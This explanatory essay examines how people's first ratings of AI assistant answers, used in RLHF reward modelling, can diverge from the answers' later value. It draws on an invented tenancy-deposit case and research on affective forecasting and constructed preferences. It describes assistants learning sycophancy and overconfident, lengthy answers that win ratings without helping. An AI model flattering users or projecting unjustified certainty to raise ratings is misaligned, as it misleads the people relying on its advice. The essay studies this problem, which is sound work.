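# First-impression ratings and the later value of AI assistant answers

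## First ratings and later value

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude ask people to rate the assistants' answers, then use the ratings to compare versions of a model and to train new ones. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* that people often give these ratings before they have acted on an answer, checked its claims or seen the consequences. A first rating is a judgment made at that point, and later value is what the answer turns out to be worth to the person. The two probably agree for many answers, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

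An invented case helps to distinguish them. A tenant has moved out of a flat, and the landlord is keeping the whole £900 deposit because of a stained carpet. The landlord offers to return £400 if the tenant drops the matter. The tenant thinks the stain was there before the tenancy, and asks an assistant how to get the money back.

Answer A is a page and a half long, with headings, a numbered plan and a draft letter. It states flatly that the landlord has no claim to the money, tells the tenant they are in the right, and advises them to refuse the offer. Answer B is three sentences long. It says the case depends on whether the tenant signed an inventory, the list of a flat's contents and their condition at the start of a tenancy, and asks for the inventory's entry on the carpet.

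The tenant would probably rate answer A higher now, but whether they would prefer B after the tribunal has ruled depends on facts they have not yet looked up. Suppose the tribunal goes by the inventory where there is one, and otherwise expects the landlord to prove the damage. If the tenant signed an inventory that lists the carpet as clean, answer A leads to a lost hearing and a £60 fee, while answer B leads the tenant to find their signature and, with luck, get the £400. If nobody drew up an inventory, the tenant recovers £900 with either answer, and B only takes one extra message. But if no inventory exists and the tenant cannot face hunting for paperwork, B may lead them to close the chat and take the £400. Answer A would then have been worth £500 more, even though its certainty was unjustified.

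### How people rate answers, and how ratings become training

The simplest first rating is a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer. Raters can also score an answer on a scale, as in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), where they rated overall quality from 1 to 7. In a preference vote, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt side by side and picks the better one. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes graded versions of this vote, including a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, used for early Claude models, that has no tie, so the rater must favor one answer.

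What a rating can show depends on its form. A tenant who sees only answer A and presses thumbs up has expressed no view of answer B. In a preference vote, the tenant sees a page and a half next to three sentences, and the difference in length is hard to miss. Thumbs may also work poorly for an answer like B because, according to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of model training at Meta, users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying reply and save their reaction for the concrete answer that follows.

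The rater may be the user or someone hired to rate answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They noted that these raters had not written most of the prompts and could misread what a user wanted. At one stage they also asked the contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. A contractor who reads the tenant's question has no deposit at stake, no inventory to look for and no hearing to attend. If a later rating means the same person's judgment after using the answer, checking it or learning the outcome, that contractor will never have one to give, however long the company waits.

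Companies also collect ratings from users themselves. Anthropic, which makes Claude, stores the whole conversation for up to five years when a user gives an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, and may train models on it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message, which about 0.1% of messages receive. They argue that hired annotators, who follow written guidelines, may not share the priorities of everyday users. Collecting ratings from users does little to change when answers are rated, since a heart given in the middle of a chat usually comes before the user has acted on the answer. Some users do act first. For example, a programmer can run the suggested code before pressing the thumb, but this later rating looks the same on the screen.

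Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train an assistant on ratings. People first rate or rank a set of answers. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict from the text of a prompt and an answer how people would rate that answer. Next, the assistant writes new answers to many prompts, and the reward model, rather than a person, scores each one. The training procedure then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the InstructGPT work, each round ended after one prompt, one answer and one score.

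The step from votes to scores needs a little arithmetic. Ouyang and colleagues showed a rater between four and nine answers at once and treated the ranking as a set of paired comparisons, so that four answers gave 6 pairs and nine gave 36. Where raters use a graded scale, Lambert reports, developers in practice mostly reduce each judgment to a chosen and a rejected answer, which discards how strongly the rater felt. The reward model gives every answer *y* a number *r(y)*, and the developers fit those numbers to the votes with a formula that goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952:

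P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of winning the vote. A one-point lead gives an answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Users give hearts and thumbs to single answers rather than choosing between two, so Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million examples to estimate the probability that an answer would receive a heart.

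In both designs the model learns to predict the rating. If raters prefer answer A when they read it, the reward model will tend to score similar answers above answers like B, and the tribunal's ruling is never used. First ratings are seldom the only influence, though. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The company also looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences when it tests a new model with a small group of users before release, so first ratings can affect which model people get even if they played a small part in training it.

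### Decision, experienced and remembered utility

Economists and psychologists have long studied the difference between what people choose and how that choice turns out for them. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguished several meanings of "utility", three of which are useful here.

Decision utility is the weight an option carries in a choice, inferred from what the person picks. A family that takes a holiday cottage by the sea over an inland one at the same price shows that the sea cottage has the higher decision utility, whatever the week turns out to be like. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome is for the person while living through it, which for the family means the mornings on the beach and also the damp bedroom. Remembered utility is how good or bad the person afterwards recalls the outcome as having been: what the family tells a friend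 in November who is thinking of booking the place. (Kahneman and colleagues use "experienced utility" more broadly, so that it covers both moment-by-moment reports and later recollection. The narrower sense is more convenient when the two may disagree.)

Their example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives a painful shock. By the next morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, which therefore have equal decision utility despite very different experienced utility. The example is deliberately extreme, and only experiments can show how often people with ordinary memories choose against their own experience.

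A first rating most resembles decision utility. The likeness is closest for a preference vote, where somebody picks one of two options and the developer infers which carries more weight. But the likeness is imperfect, because the family has to pay for the cottage and sleep in it, while a tenant who votes for answer A can still go and look for the inventory, and a hired rater commits to nothing.

A reader may also give a thumbs up simply because reading the answer was pleasant or a relief. For some answers, that experience is nearly all of their value, and it is over by the time of the rating. Lambert's lecture, for example, begins by comparing two models' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Little happens after someone reads such a poem, so a judgment on first reading seems about as good as any. In the deposit example, the experience of reading is a small part of what is at stake.

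A rater who has only read an answer has to predict what will follow from it. Kahneman and colleagues call a belief about the experienced utility of an outcome "predicted utility", and psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings "affective forecasting". For AI assistants, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, similarly distinguish foresight, where the evaluator rates an answer on an expectation of what will follow, from hindsight, where the evaluator has seen an outcome. They add that the answer can itself influence the expectation, a difficulty with no close parallel in the toaster example. Whereas a brochure is separate from the cottage it describes, Answer A contains both the advice and the assurance that the advice will work, and that assurance may be most of what the tenant has to judge it by.

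A later rating corresponds to remembered utility and shares the weaknesses of memory. A tenant who loses may blame the tribunal and think no worse of answer A, while one who wins may credit A with a victory that came from the landlord's missing paperwork. The tenant also follows only one answer, so their later rating of the other is partly guesswork. Later value is therefore broader than a later rating. It can also mean a measured result, such as pounds recovered, or experience, such as the weeks of worry before the hearing, and these measures may not agree. Kahneman and colleagues limit their analysis to cases where "a separate value judgment" has made experienced utility a relevant criterion. Somebody who mainly wants £900 back may reasonably care more about the money than about how pleasant it was to pursue.

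### The question and three suspected symptoms

How far do first ratings diverge from the later value of the same answers to the same people, and is the divergence in a consistent direction? The direction matters at least as much as the size. Random errors tend to cancel out when a reward model learns from many thousands of ratings, but if the errors consistently favour one feature, the reward model will learn to favour it too.

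It also matters whether a first rating is wrong only about how good an answer is or also about which answer is better. Suppose the tenant rates answer A 7 out of 7 today and 5 after the hearing, and would rate answer B 4 both times. The first rating of A was too high, but A is still the better answer. If A's later rating is 2 instead, B turns out to be better. First ratings could also be too low. A request for a document, an unwelcome correction or an exercise given in place of a solution can seem unhelpful at first and prove useful later.

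Length, confidence and agreeable tone are the main suspected surface features, meaning visible properties that can raise a rating without raising later value. Readers can see all three at first reading, when they often cannot tell whether the advice is accurate. Length has been the easiest to notice. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), uses the word "chattiness" for the growing length of answers from models trained with RLHF, together with their heavy formatting, bulleted lists and emojis. A long answer looks thorough, but the tenant cannot tell from its length whether it contains the missing fact. Readers may similarly mistake confidence for knowledge. Agreeable tone includes ordinary warmth, but it can become sycophancy, which means agreeing with or affirming a user where an independent judgment would not. Answer A does this when it declares the tenant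 to be in the right before anyone has seen the inventory.

None of these properties is a fault in itself. A plan for a tribunal claim may need a page and a half, some legal questions have definite answers, and a little encouragement could get a nervous tenant to file the claim. Each is a symptom of the gap only where it raises first ratings more than later value justifies. The tenant's vote could not establish that for any of them, because answer A has all three and also gives different advice from B. A fair test would change one property at a time, by giving the same advice at half the length, with "probably" in front of its main claim, or without the sentence that takes the tenant's side.

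## Theory: what a first rating has to predict

A tenant who rates answer A before looking for the inventory is doing two things at once. They are guessing how the advice will turn out, and they are reacting to how it reads. A simple sum separates the two:

R = P + S

Here R is the first rating, P is the reader's prediction of the answer's later value, and S is what liking for surface features adds on top of that prediction. If V is the later value, on the same scale, then the error in the first rating is:

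R − V = (P − V) + S

A first rating can be wrong because the reader predicted the result badly, because they liked something that doesn't affect it, or both. The two errors can also offset each other.

Take the version of the deposit case in which the tenant signed an inventory that lists the carpet as clean, so that answer B serves them better. With invented numbers on a seven-point scale, the sum might look like this:

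| | Later value V | Prediction P | Surface liking S | First rating R | Error R − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 | +2.5 |
| Answer B | 4 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 3.8 | −0.2 |

Answer A's first rating is 0.7 higher than Answer B's, but its later value is 2 lower, so the order reverses. Answer B's first rating is close to its later value only because the tenant underestimated that value by 0.5 and then rated the answer 0.3 higher than the prediction warranted.

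The tenant predicts the same value for both answers, so surface liking decides the vote. Removing the surface features would not fix the problem, because without S the answers tie at 3.5 and the tenant has no reason to prefer either. If the tenant predicted value perfectly but still liked headings and reassurance, B, the better answer, would win by 4.3 to 3. In general, the better answer loses when the errors favour the worse one by more than the difference in value. Here the errors favour A by 2.7, which is more than the difference in value of 2.

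It would be much less serious if all ratings fell equally, because no ranking would change. If both ratings dropped by 1.5 points after the hearing, A would still lead by 0.7. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only that difference, so a reward model would learn the same preference from either set of ratings. A developer who finds that ratings fall after users act on the answers therefore still has to check whether they fall further for some kinds of answer than for others.

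Length raises P if the tenant treats it as evidence that the assistant knows housing law, while any pleasure they take in reading that they are in the right raises S. A rating records only the total, but a developer could get closer to P by asking how likely the letter is to recover the deposit. Pleasure in reading counts toward V when it is part of what the person wanted, as with the goldfish poem, and S covers only the excess. One tenant's V also includes luck, so a sensible prediction can precede a bad result. Only a pattern across many tenants would show that readers predict badly.

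### Why predictions miss

Readers often cannot check an answer just by reading it. Answer A's statement that the landlord has no claim depends on whether a signed inventory exists, and the tenant would have to look in a drawer to find out. The tenant also has to predict their own behaviour, because answer B is worth little to someone who will never look.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) examine a similar problem in ratings of an AI agent's behaviour in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. In one example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road well away from it. A rater who sees only part of each drive should prefer the cliff road if they believe the car will steer well afterwards, and the longer road if they believe it may not. In an experiment, the researchers shifted human raters' preferences by changing what the raters believed about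 the agent's abilities. The tenant's beliefs concern housing law and their own persistence, but here too, people who want the same outcome can vote differently because they expect different things to happen next.

Readers may see a property of an answer without knowing how to judge it. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Those who saw only one tended to offer more if it was intact, although the evidence for that difference alone was weak (p = 0.1). Students can recognise a torn cover even though few of them know whether 10,000 entries is a lot.

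Hsee hypothesises that when people see one option at a time, they give less weight to properties that are hard to judge on their own and more weight to those that are easy to judge. In another study, 112 students set salaries for one or both of two programmers. One had high grades and little experience of the relevant computer language, and the other had middling grades and much more experience. The students said they had a clearer idea of what the grades meant than of what the experience meant. Those who saw only one candidate offered more if that candidate had the high grades, while those who saw both offered slightly more to the candidate with more experience.

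A thumbs up on a single answer is this kind of isolated judgment. The tenant probably doesn't know how much a good reply about deposits should cover, but can see that answer A is tidy and supports their position. Seeing answer B as well might help, because its question about the inventory could alert the tenant to something A left out, much as the larger dictionary made the smaller one look incomplete. On this account, a preference vote may predict later value better than a thumbs rating.

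Comparison can also mislead. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) point out that people usually compare options when they choose but live with only one afterwards. They argue that decision utility therefore depends on the comparison, while experienced utility depends on the chosen option alone, so people exaggerate the differences between options when choosing. They call this "distinction bias".

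In one experiment, 249 students imagined that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. Some considered four sales figures together and predicted how happy each would make them, from 1 to 9. They gave 3.3 for selling 80 copies and 8.5 for selling 240. Separate groups, who each considered only one figure, gave 7.1 for 80 copies and 7.9 for 240. Comparing the figures made the difference about seven times as large. But it reduced the difference between selling 80 copies and selling none, from 5 points between the separate groups to 1.7.

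Hsee and Zhang explain this by saying that people who see only one option can tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good or bad. Comparison therefore magnifies differences of degree, such as 80 copies against 240, and is less likely to magnify differences of kind, such as some copies against none. It can also lead people to choose the option that makes them less happy. In a task that paired chocolates with memories, most choosers took the bigger chocolate with the unpleasant memory, although people were happier with the smaller chocolate and the pleasant memory.

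The poem-book students only imagined their feelings, so that study cannot show how anyone would actually have felt. A further experiment with 360 students compared predicted feelings with reported ones. Some students read a list of 10 or 25 positive or negative words, while others predicted how such a list would make them feel. Students who compared all the lists expected the longer ones to have a stronger effect, but the longer lists did not. Students who considered only one list made predictions much closer to the readers' reports, so the error seems to have come from comparing the lists rather than from not having read them. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the experiments and found the poem-book pattern again. The *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's atlas of replication studies nevertheless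 lists the overall outcome as mixed.

If the bias carries over from happiness to advice, preference votes should exaggerate differences of degree between answers. Answer A's extra length helps it in a comparison with B, but the tenant will take only one answer to the hearing, where four extra headings are unlikely to matter. Whether an answer deals with the inventory is closer to a difference of kind, although the tenant may not realise this yet and may see it as just another detail. Rating each answer on its own would avoid the exaggeration, but the tenant would then have to judge completeness with nothing to compare it to.

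### Is there a preference to get wrong?

The sum treats V as a fixed value that P can match or miss. Research on how people form preferences casts doubt on this assumption. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) argues that people often construct their preferences while answering a question about them.

For first ratings, the challenge goes roughly as follows:

1. If people have a settled ranking of some options, equivalent ways of asking for it should produce the same ranking.
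2. Equivalent ways of asking often produce different rankings.
3. So people often have no settled ranking beforehand, and construct one when somebody asks.
4. A later rating also answers somebody's question, so people construct that one too.
5. A first rating that differs from a later rating has therefore not missed a value that was there all along.

There is good evidence that people's rankings change with the question they are asked. In one of the studies Slovic reviews, gamblers on the floor of a Las Vegas casino considered two bets. One offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet was worth 9 chips on average. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but when they had to name a selling price for each, 87% of those who had chosen the safer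 bet asked more for the riskier one.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate these reversals with experiments designed to address thirteen possible flaws they had listed in the earlier work, but the reversals remained. Scoring answers out of seven and voting for the preferred one are also two ways of judging the same answers, so a reader could plausibly score answer A higher but vote for answer B.

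Inconsistent reports do not by themselves show that a person has no preference. A bathroom scale may give different readings on tiles and carpet, but the person standing on it still has a weight. Braga and Starmer (2005) explore an interpretation of this sort in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, in which the anomalies are errors in what people state. This interpretation is hard to check because nobody has an instrument for preferences that is as uncontroversial as a good scale is for weight.

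Some evidence that people construct their preferences also suggests that they have something stable underneath. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, which looks like construction, but then returned to baseline within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. The back cover of Lichtenstein and Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (2006) describes people building preferences from available cues "even when these cues lead us astray", which suggests that there is some standard to depart from.

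The results hardest to reconcile with a fixed V come from Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The students can hardly have had a firm idea beforehand of what the keyboard was worth to them. But more than 95% of all the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball.

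So the arbitrary number changed the level of the valuations but largely preserved the order of similar products. For a developer who uses only rankings, this is close to the harmless case of an equal fall. It is more worrying for scores and thumbs, which depend on the level. The order may not always be reliable either. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (2005), by the same researchers, presents three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

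Plott (1996), in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, proposed a different explanation, the discovered preference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people have preferences but need to learn what they are "through a process of reflection and practice" (quoted in Tufano, 2008, *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*). Their early choices contain errors, and later ones come closer to what they want. If this is right, V already exists when the tenant gives the first rating, even if the tenant cannot yet report it.

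A simpler reply to the argument from construction is that many outcomes, such as whether code runs or answer A's failure at the hearing, do not depend on anyone's preferences. The tenant's prediction includes a belief about what the tribunal will decide and a judgment of how much the £400 will matter. The argument applies only to that judgment, which may be partly constructed. Its conclusion also equates later value with a later rating, which is only one way to measure it.

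Slovic's position still allows criticism of a first rating. He discusses surveys that ask people to price environmental improvements, and endorses a proposal that survey designers act as architects, "working to build a defensible expression of value", rather than as archaeologists uncovering one. A preference that someone builds after seeing the relevant facts and trade-offs is presumably more defensible than one built in ten seconds from a page layout. V could then mean the judgment a person would reach under good conditions, even if no such judgment existed beforehand. That seems a reasonable fallback, though people will disagree about which conditions are good.

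### A bug fix, a holiday plan and a comforting message

How much the dispute matters depends on the answer being rated. Suppose a programmer asks why an online shop is producing wrong invoices, and the assistant supplies a tidy patch that works for sales but crashes on refunds. The programmer reads the patch and rates it 6 out of 7. We don't need a theory of preference to call that rating too high, because the programmer wanted working invoices. The constructed-preference view applies only to the programmer's other preferences, such as for compact code or more comments. P − V can be large here, but running the patch on a refund would reveal most of the difference in a minute.

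A first rating of a holiday plan is harder to assess. A couple with a free week asks where to go and chooses a plan with four towns over one with two. If the plan relies on a bus that doesn't run on Sundays, their first rating missed a definite fault. It is less clear whether they prefer variety or rest. Followers of Plott would say that the couple have a preference and may discover it during the trip. Followers of Slovic would say that reading the four-town plan helped create the wish for variety, and that the two-town plan might have created a wish for quiet. Asking the couple afterwards can't settle this, because they take only one of the holidays. Both sides could agree that the first rating was wrong about the bus, and it seems fair to leave open whether it was wrong about variety.

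Suppose someone writes to an assistant after their father's funeral, ashamed of a quarrel they never resolved, and a kind reply gives them some comfort. As with the goldfish poem, an immediate rating should be close to V, and the warmth that pleased them is part of that value. They probably had no ranking of possible condolences in mind, as Slovic would expect, but that matters little when the value lies in the experience itself. If the reply also advises them to avoid their mother for a while, the rating may be further from V, because that advice has consequences and its warmth may make it sound wiser than it is.

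### Experience, familiarity and stakes

Both sides expect familiarity with a subject to help. When Hsee and Zhang repeated the poem-book study with a professor's grades, from A to D, instead of sales figures, students who compared and students who did not gave almost identical answers. Students know how good a B is without seeing a C next to it. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, suggest that people construct preferences when they are new to a kind of product and rely on more stable ones later. In their example, a first-time parent cannot say whether a pushchair should be heavy or light, but a parent who has pushed a heavy one can. A housing adviser who read answer A would probably notice the missing question about the inventory at once. Long familiarity with the assistant would not necessarily help the tenant notice it.

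Practice in choosing seems to make people more consistent. Hoeffler and Ariely had 39 students make 12 choices among microwave ovens and then rate all the ovens. In the first half of the session, 60% of choices conflicted with the student's final ratings, compared with 49% in the second half. The students also chose faster as they went on. The improvement is modest, and part of it could be because the later choices were closer in time to the final ratings. More importantly, being consistent with one's final opinion doesn't show that the opinion is right.

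Confidence is an even weaker sign. In another of their experiments, 84 students chose among annoying noises that came with different payments. Some began with easy choices, in which one noise was as loud and as long as the other but paid more. Others began with real trade-offs. In the main series of choices that followed, the students who had begun with easy ones felt surer of their preferences but were no more consistent. Hoeffler and Ariely suggest that these students mistook the ease of the task for knowledge of their own tastes. An assistant that makes hard decisions look easy might have a similar effect on its users, though this experiment did not test that.

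Plott's and Slovic's theories could both explain why experienced users give steadier ratings, but they differ more clearly about people who start with different first impressions. If people discover preferences they already have, as Plott argues, experience should gradually remove the effect of an arbitrary starting point. If they construct preferences, as Slovic argues, and then try to be consistent, the effect could last indefinitely.

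Experiments suggest that people construct their valuations when asked for them, at least for unfamiliar experiences. Ariely and colleagues played an unpleasant noise to 132 people, then asked one group whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and another whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine further trials, the 50-cent group demanded about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group about 40. The groups' prices showed no sign of converging, although everyone had heard the noise before naming a price.

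Tufano asked 200 students how much money they would need to drink a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet soft drink. The students bid in small groups over six rounds and saw their group's price after each round. At first the groups' average bids did not differ reliably. By the sixth round, differences between groups accounted for 57% of the variation in bids, up from 17%. The students had apparently moved towards whatever price their group produced. However, Tufano tried to influence the first bids with arbitrary prices, as Ariely and colleagues had done, and found no effect. He suspects that asking yes-or-no questions instead of inviting people to name a price explains the different results, so anchoring may depend on the form of the question.

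Other experiments support Plott's hypothesis. *Preference Discovery*, a paper that builds it into standard economic theory, cites several in which errors and biases declined as people made repeated choices with feedback. Slovic reports that researchers eventually eliminated the casino reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The type of experience probably matters. Someone who rates a thousand answers without learning how any of them turned out gets no practice at predicting. A programmer who runs every patch does get the feedback that Plott's account requires.

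Experience can also change what a person wants. Chapman and Gneezy (2024) distinguish discovering a preference from acquiring a taste, and Hoeffler and Ariely give the example of drinkers who begin with sweet, light beer and come to like bitter beer. Similarly, a student might dislike an assistant that sets exercises and later be glad that it did. The student's first rating could have been a poor prediction or an accurate report of tastes that later changed, and we could not tell which from a later rating alone.

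Higher stakes should reduce the gap if first ratings are wrong because people do not try hard enough, but extra effort will help less if people lack a settled preference or the necessary facts. Ariely and colleagues repeated the noise experiment with ten times the duration and ten times the money, using digits from people's social security numbers as the starting price. People with high numbers still demanded $5.76 on average to listen, against $3.55 for those with low numbers. Both groups' comparisons with other experiences seemed sound, however, because the starting price made no detectable difference when they ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test.

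Slovic's review reports a similar result for the bets. When one economist put the money on the desk in front of people and increased the possible losses, reversals became somewhat less common but did not disappear. These people already had all the relevant information. The tenant does not, and rereading answer A would not tell them whether they signed the inventory, even with £900 at stake. Higher stakes are more likely to help by giving the tenant a reason to check, but any rating they give after checking is a later rating, not a first one.

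## Psychology experiments: choices compared with later experience

In many experiments, psychologists have asked people to make a prediction or a choice and then measured their later experience. Ratings of AI answers usually don't include that later measurement. The participants judged things like yogurt, posters and video players rather than text, so not every result applies to an assistant's answers.

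In Kahneman and Snell's *Predicting a changing taste* (1992), people predicted how their liking for plain yogurt and some short pieces of music would change over a week, and then ate the yogurt and heard the music every day. The most common prediction was that they would like the yogurt or music less, even when they came to like it more or dislike it less. The changes individuals predicted had little or no correlation with the changes they experienced.

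The participants' tastes were fairly stable, however, so their reaction to the yogurt on Monday was some guide to their reaction the next Monday, although their predictions of how it would change were not. If the same is true of text, a rater who reports how useful an answer seems now may do no worse than one who tries to guess how their opinion will change. Participants also tended to be too pessimistic. A lonely person who expects to tire of talking to an assistant every evening could be wrong in the same way, though a week-long yogurt experiment is weak evidence for that.

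### Overestimating how much an event will matter

Most research on affective forecasting concerns more important events. Its best-known finding is the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long a future event will affect one's feelings. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) focused on duration.

The researchers asked students at the University of Texas how happy they were in general, from 1 to 7. Students who had never been through a break-up also predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and single students predicted how happy they would be six months into a relationship. The researchers compared these forecasts with reports from other students who had been through the same events. They made a similar comparison between assistant professors who had not yet faced a decision on tenure (a permanent post) and former assistant professors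 who had.

| Event | Average forecast | Average report from people after the event |
|---|---|---|
| New relationship, up to six months | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Break-up in the past two months | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| Success in getting tenure, past five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Failure to get tenure, past five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |

The single students were about right. The 194 students who imagined a break-up expected to be much less happy than the 36 who had recently had one actually were. The 194 rated their current happiness at 5.27, which was no higher than the 36 rated theirs.

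Because different people made the forecasts and the reports, the comparison can't show that any individual was wrong. Some of the 36 students may have ended the relationship themselves and felt relieved, while the forecasters may have pictured someone leaving them. The tenure study largely avoids this problem, since hardly anyone wants to miss tenure. But only seven people in it had missed tenure in the past five years, and only a third of the assistant professors returned the questionnaire.

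Gilbert and colleagues suggest six causes. People may picture the event wrongly, hold mistaken beliefs about what makes people happy, exaggerate to motivate or brace themselves, or start from their immediate reaction and allow too little for the passage of time. They may also think about the event and forget everything else that will be going on, which is called focalism. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who imagine the joy of a big win and forget their deadlines at work. The tenant reading answer A is probably thinking mostly about the £900, but by the hearing a new job may be taking up most of their attention.

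The sixth cause is immune neglect, or failing to foresee how well one will cope. People explain away their failures, find fault with whoever rejected them, and decide that they never wanted what they failed to get. They seldom notice themselves doing this, so they don't allow for it in their forecasts. Since people cope this way only with bad events, immune neglect could explain why the students were right about new relationships and wrong about break-ups.

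A later experiment in the same paper tested this explanation with job applications. A single interviewer decided on some applications, while a panel had to agree on others. One person's verdict is easier to dismiss than a panel's, but people expected rejection to feel about equally bad either way.

Immune neglect, the tendency to underestimate how well we will cope with bad feelings, might make some first ratings too low. Suppose an assistant tells a novelist that the first hundred pages of their book are dull. The novelist expects to feel crushed for weeks and rates the answer 2 out of 7, but within days feels cheerful and is cutting pages. For immune neglect to have this effect, the expected hurt would have to lower the rating, which none of these experiments tested.

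### Does the question create the error?

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that part of the apparent bias comes from how researchers word the question. Suppose a researcher asks a voter to predict how happy they will be in general a week after their candidate loses. The voter may take this as a question about the election and answer 3. A week after the defeat, the researcher asks how happy they are in general. The voter thinks about their health, their friends and a good lunch, and answers 5. Because the voter interpreted the two questions differently, the difference between the answers can be mistaken for a forecasting error.

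In these researchers' studies, 75% to 81% of the people asked the general question misinterpreted it. Forecasts were more accurate when the researchers made clear what they were asking. The same objection applies to the break-up and tenure results, because Gilbert and colleagues asked people both to forecast and to report their happiness in general.

Levine and colleagues had relied partly on a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert objected that the meta-analysis left out many studies that contradicted its conclusion, classified studies badly, merged conditions meant to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. Levine and colleagues answered in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern stayed the same with or without the exclusions and recoding Wilson and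 Gilbert recommended.

The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, and is mainly about how much people overestimate the initial strength of their feelings. According to Wilson and Gilbert, the other side accepts that people may overestimate how long those feelings will last.

A comparison of first and later ratings could go wrong in the way Levine and colleagues describe unless both questions are about the answer. For example, an assistant might ask the tenant today how good its answer was, and two months later ask how happy they are with the deposit claim. The second score would also reflect the landlord's rudeness and the tribunal's delays, so a lower score would be weak evidence that the first rating was too high.

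### Errors of size and errors of order

People are very accurate at predicting whether an event will make them feel good or bad, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025). If they misjudge only how strong the feeling will be or how long it will last, they may still rank the options correctly. The assistant professors expected a difference of about 2.5 points between getting tenure and missing it, while the former assistant professors reported a difference of about 0.5. The sample was small, but these figures suggest that the forecasters exaggerated the difference almost fivefold and still ranked the outcomes correctly.

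Exaggeration can reverse a ranking if it favours one option more than the other. Suppose someone who dreads speaking in meetings asks an assistant for help. One answer reassures them and improves their mood by 6 points. Another gives them a practice routine that improves it by 2 points. They expect both effects to last four weeks, which makes the reassurance worth 6 × 4 = 24 and the routine worth 2 × 4 = 8. But the reassurance wears off after one week, so it is worth only 6, while the routine's effect lasts the full four weeks and is worth 8.

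This person correctly predicted the direction and strength of both effects but chose the worse answer because they misjudged how long one effect would last. If both effects had faded after a week, reassurance would have been the better choice, by 6 to 2. The impact bias therefore matters most for a preference vote when one answer has a brief effect and the other a lasting one.

People can also misjudge how much different qualities will matter to them. In *Feature Fatigue*, Thompson, Hamilton and Rust (2005) ran three studies of products such as digital video players, with groups of 130 to 190 undergraduates, according to the CBS News article *Feature Fatigue Hits Gadget Users*. In the first study, students expected extra features to make a product more capable but harder to use, and they still preferred the products with more of them. In the second, students chose the features themselves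 and again recognised that more features would make the product harder to use.

The third study compared opinions of products with few, some or many features before and after use. Thompson and colleagues found that before using a product, people gave more weight to what it could do, and afterwards to how easy it was to use. Both novices and experts could show the effect. Evidently, the students did not avoid the extra features even though they knew these would be awkward.

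*Feature Fatigue Research Proves Simpler Products Are Better* (2006), a press release from the Robert H. Smith School of Business, reported that 66% of people preferred the model with the most features in a study where they chose by features alone. In a later study, where people could use the product, 56% preferred a simpler one. These figures come from two studies, so we cannot tell from them how many individuals changed their minds. They also suggest that a large minority still wanted the most features after trying the product.

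Other results make the reversal more convincing. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Which Features Increase Customer Retention?* describes a study in which people were at first more inclined to choose a player with 21 features than one with seven. After a series of tasks, those who used the 21-feature player were less satisfied than those who used the simpler one, and less likely to say they would choose the same player again. But the trial was short, and someone who owned the 21-feature player for a year might learn to use the extra features and be glad of them.

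### When giving reasons makes a choice worse

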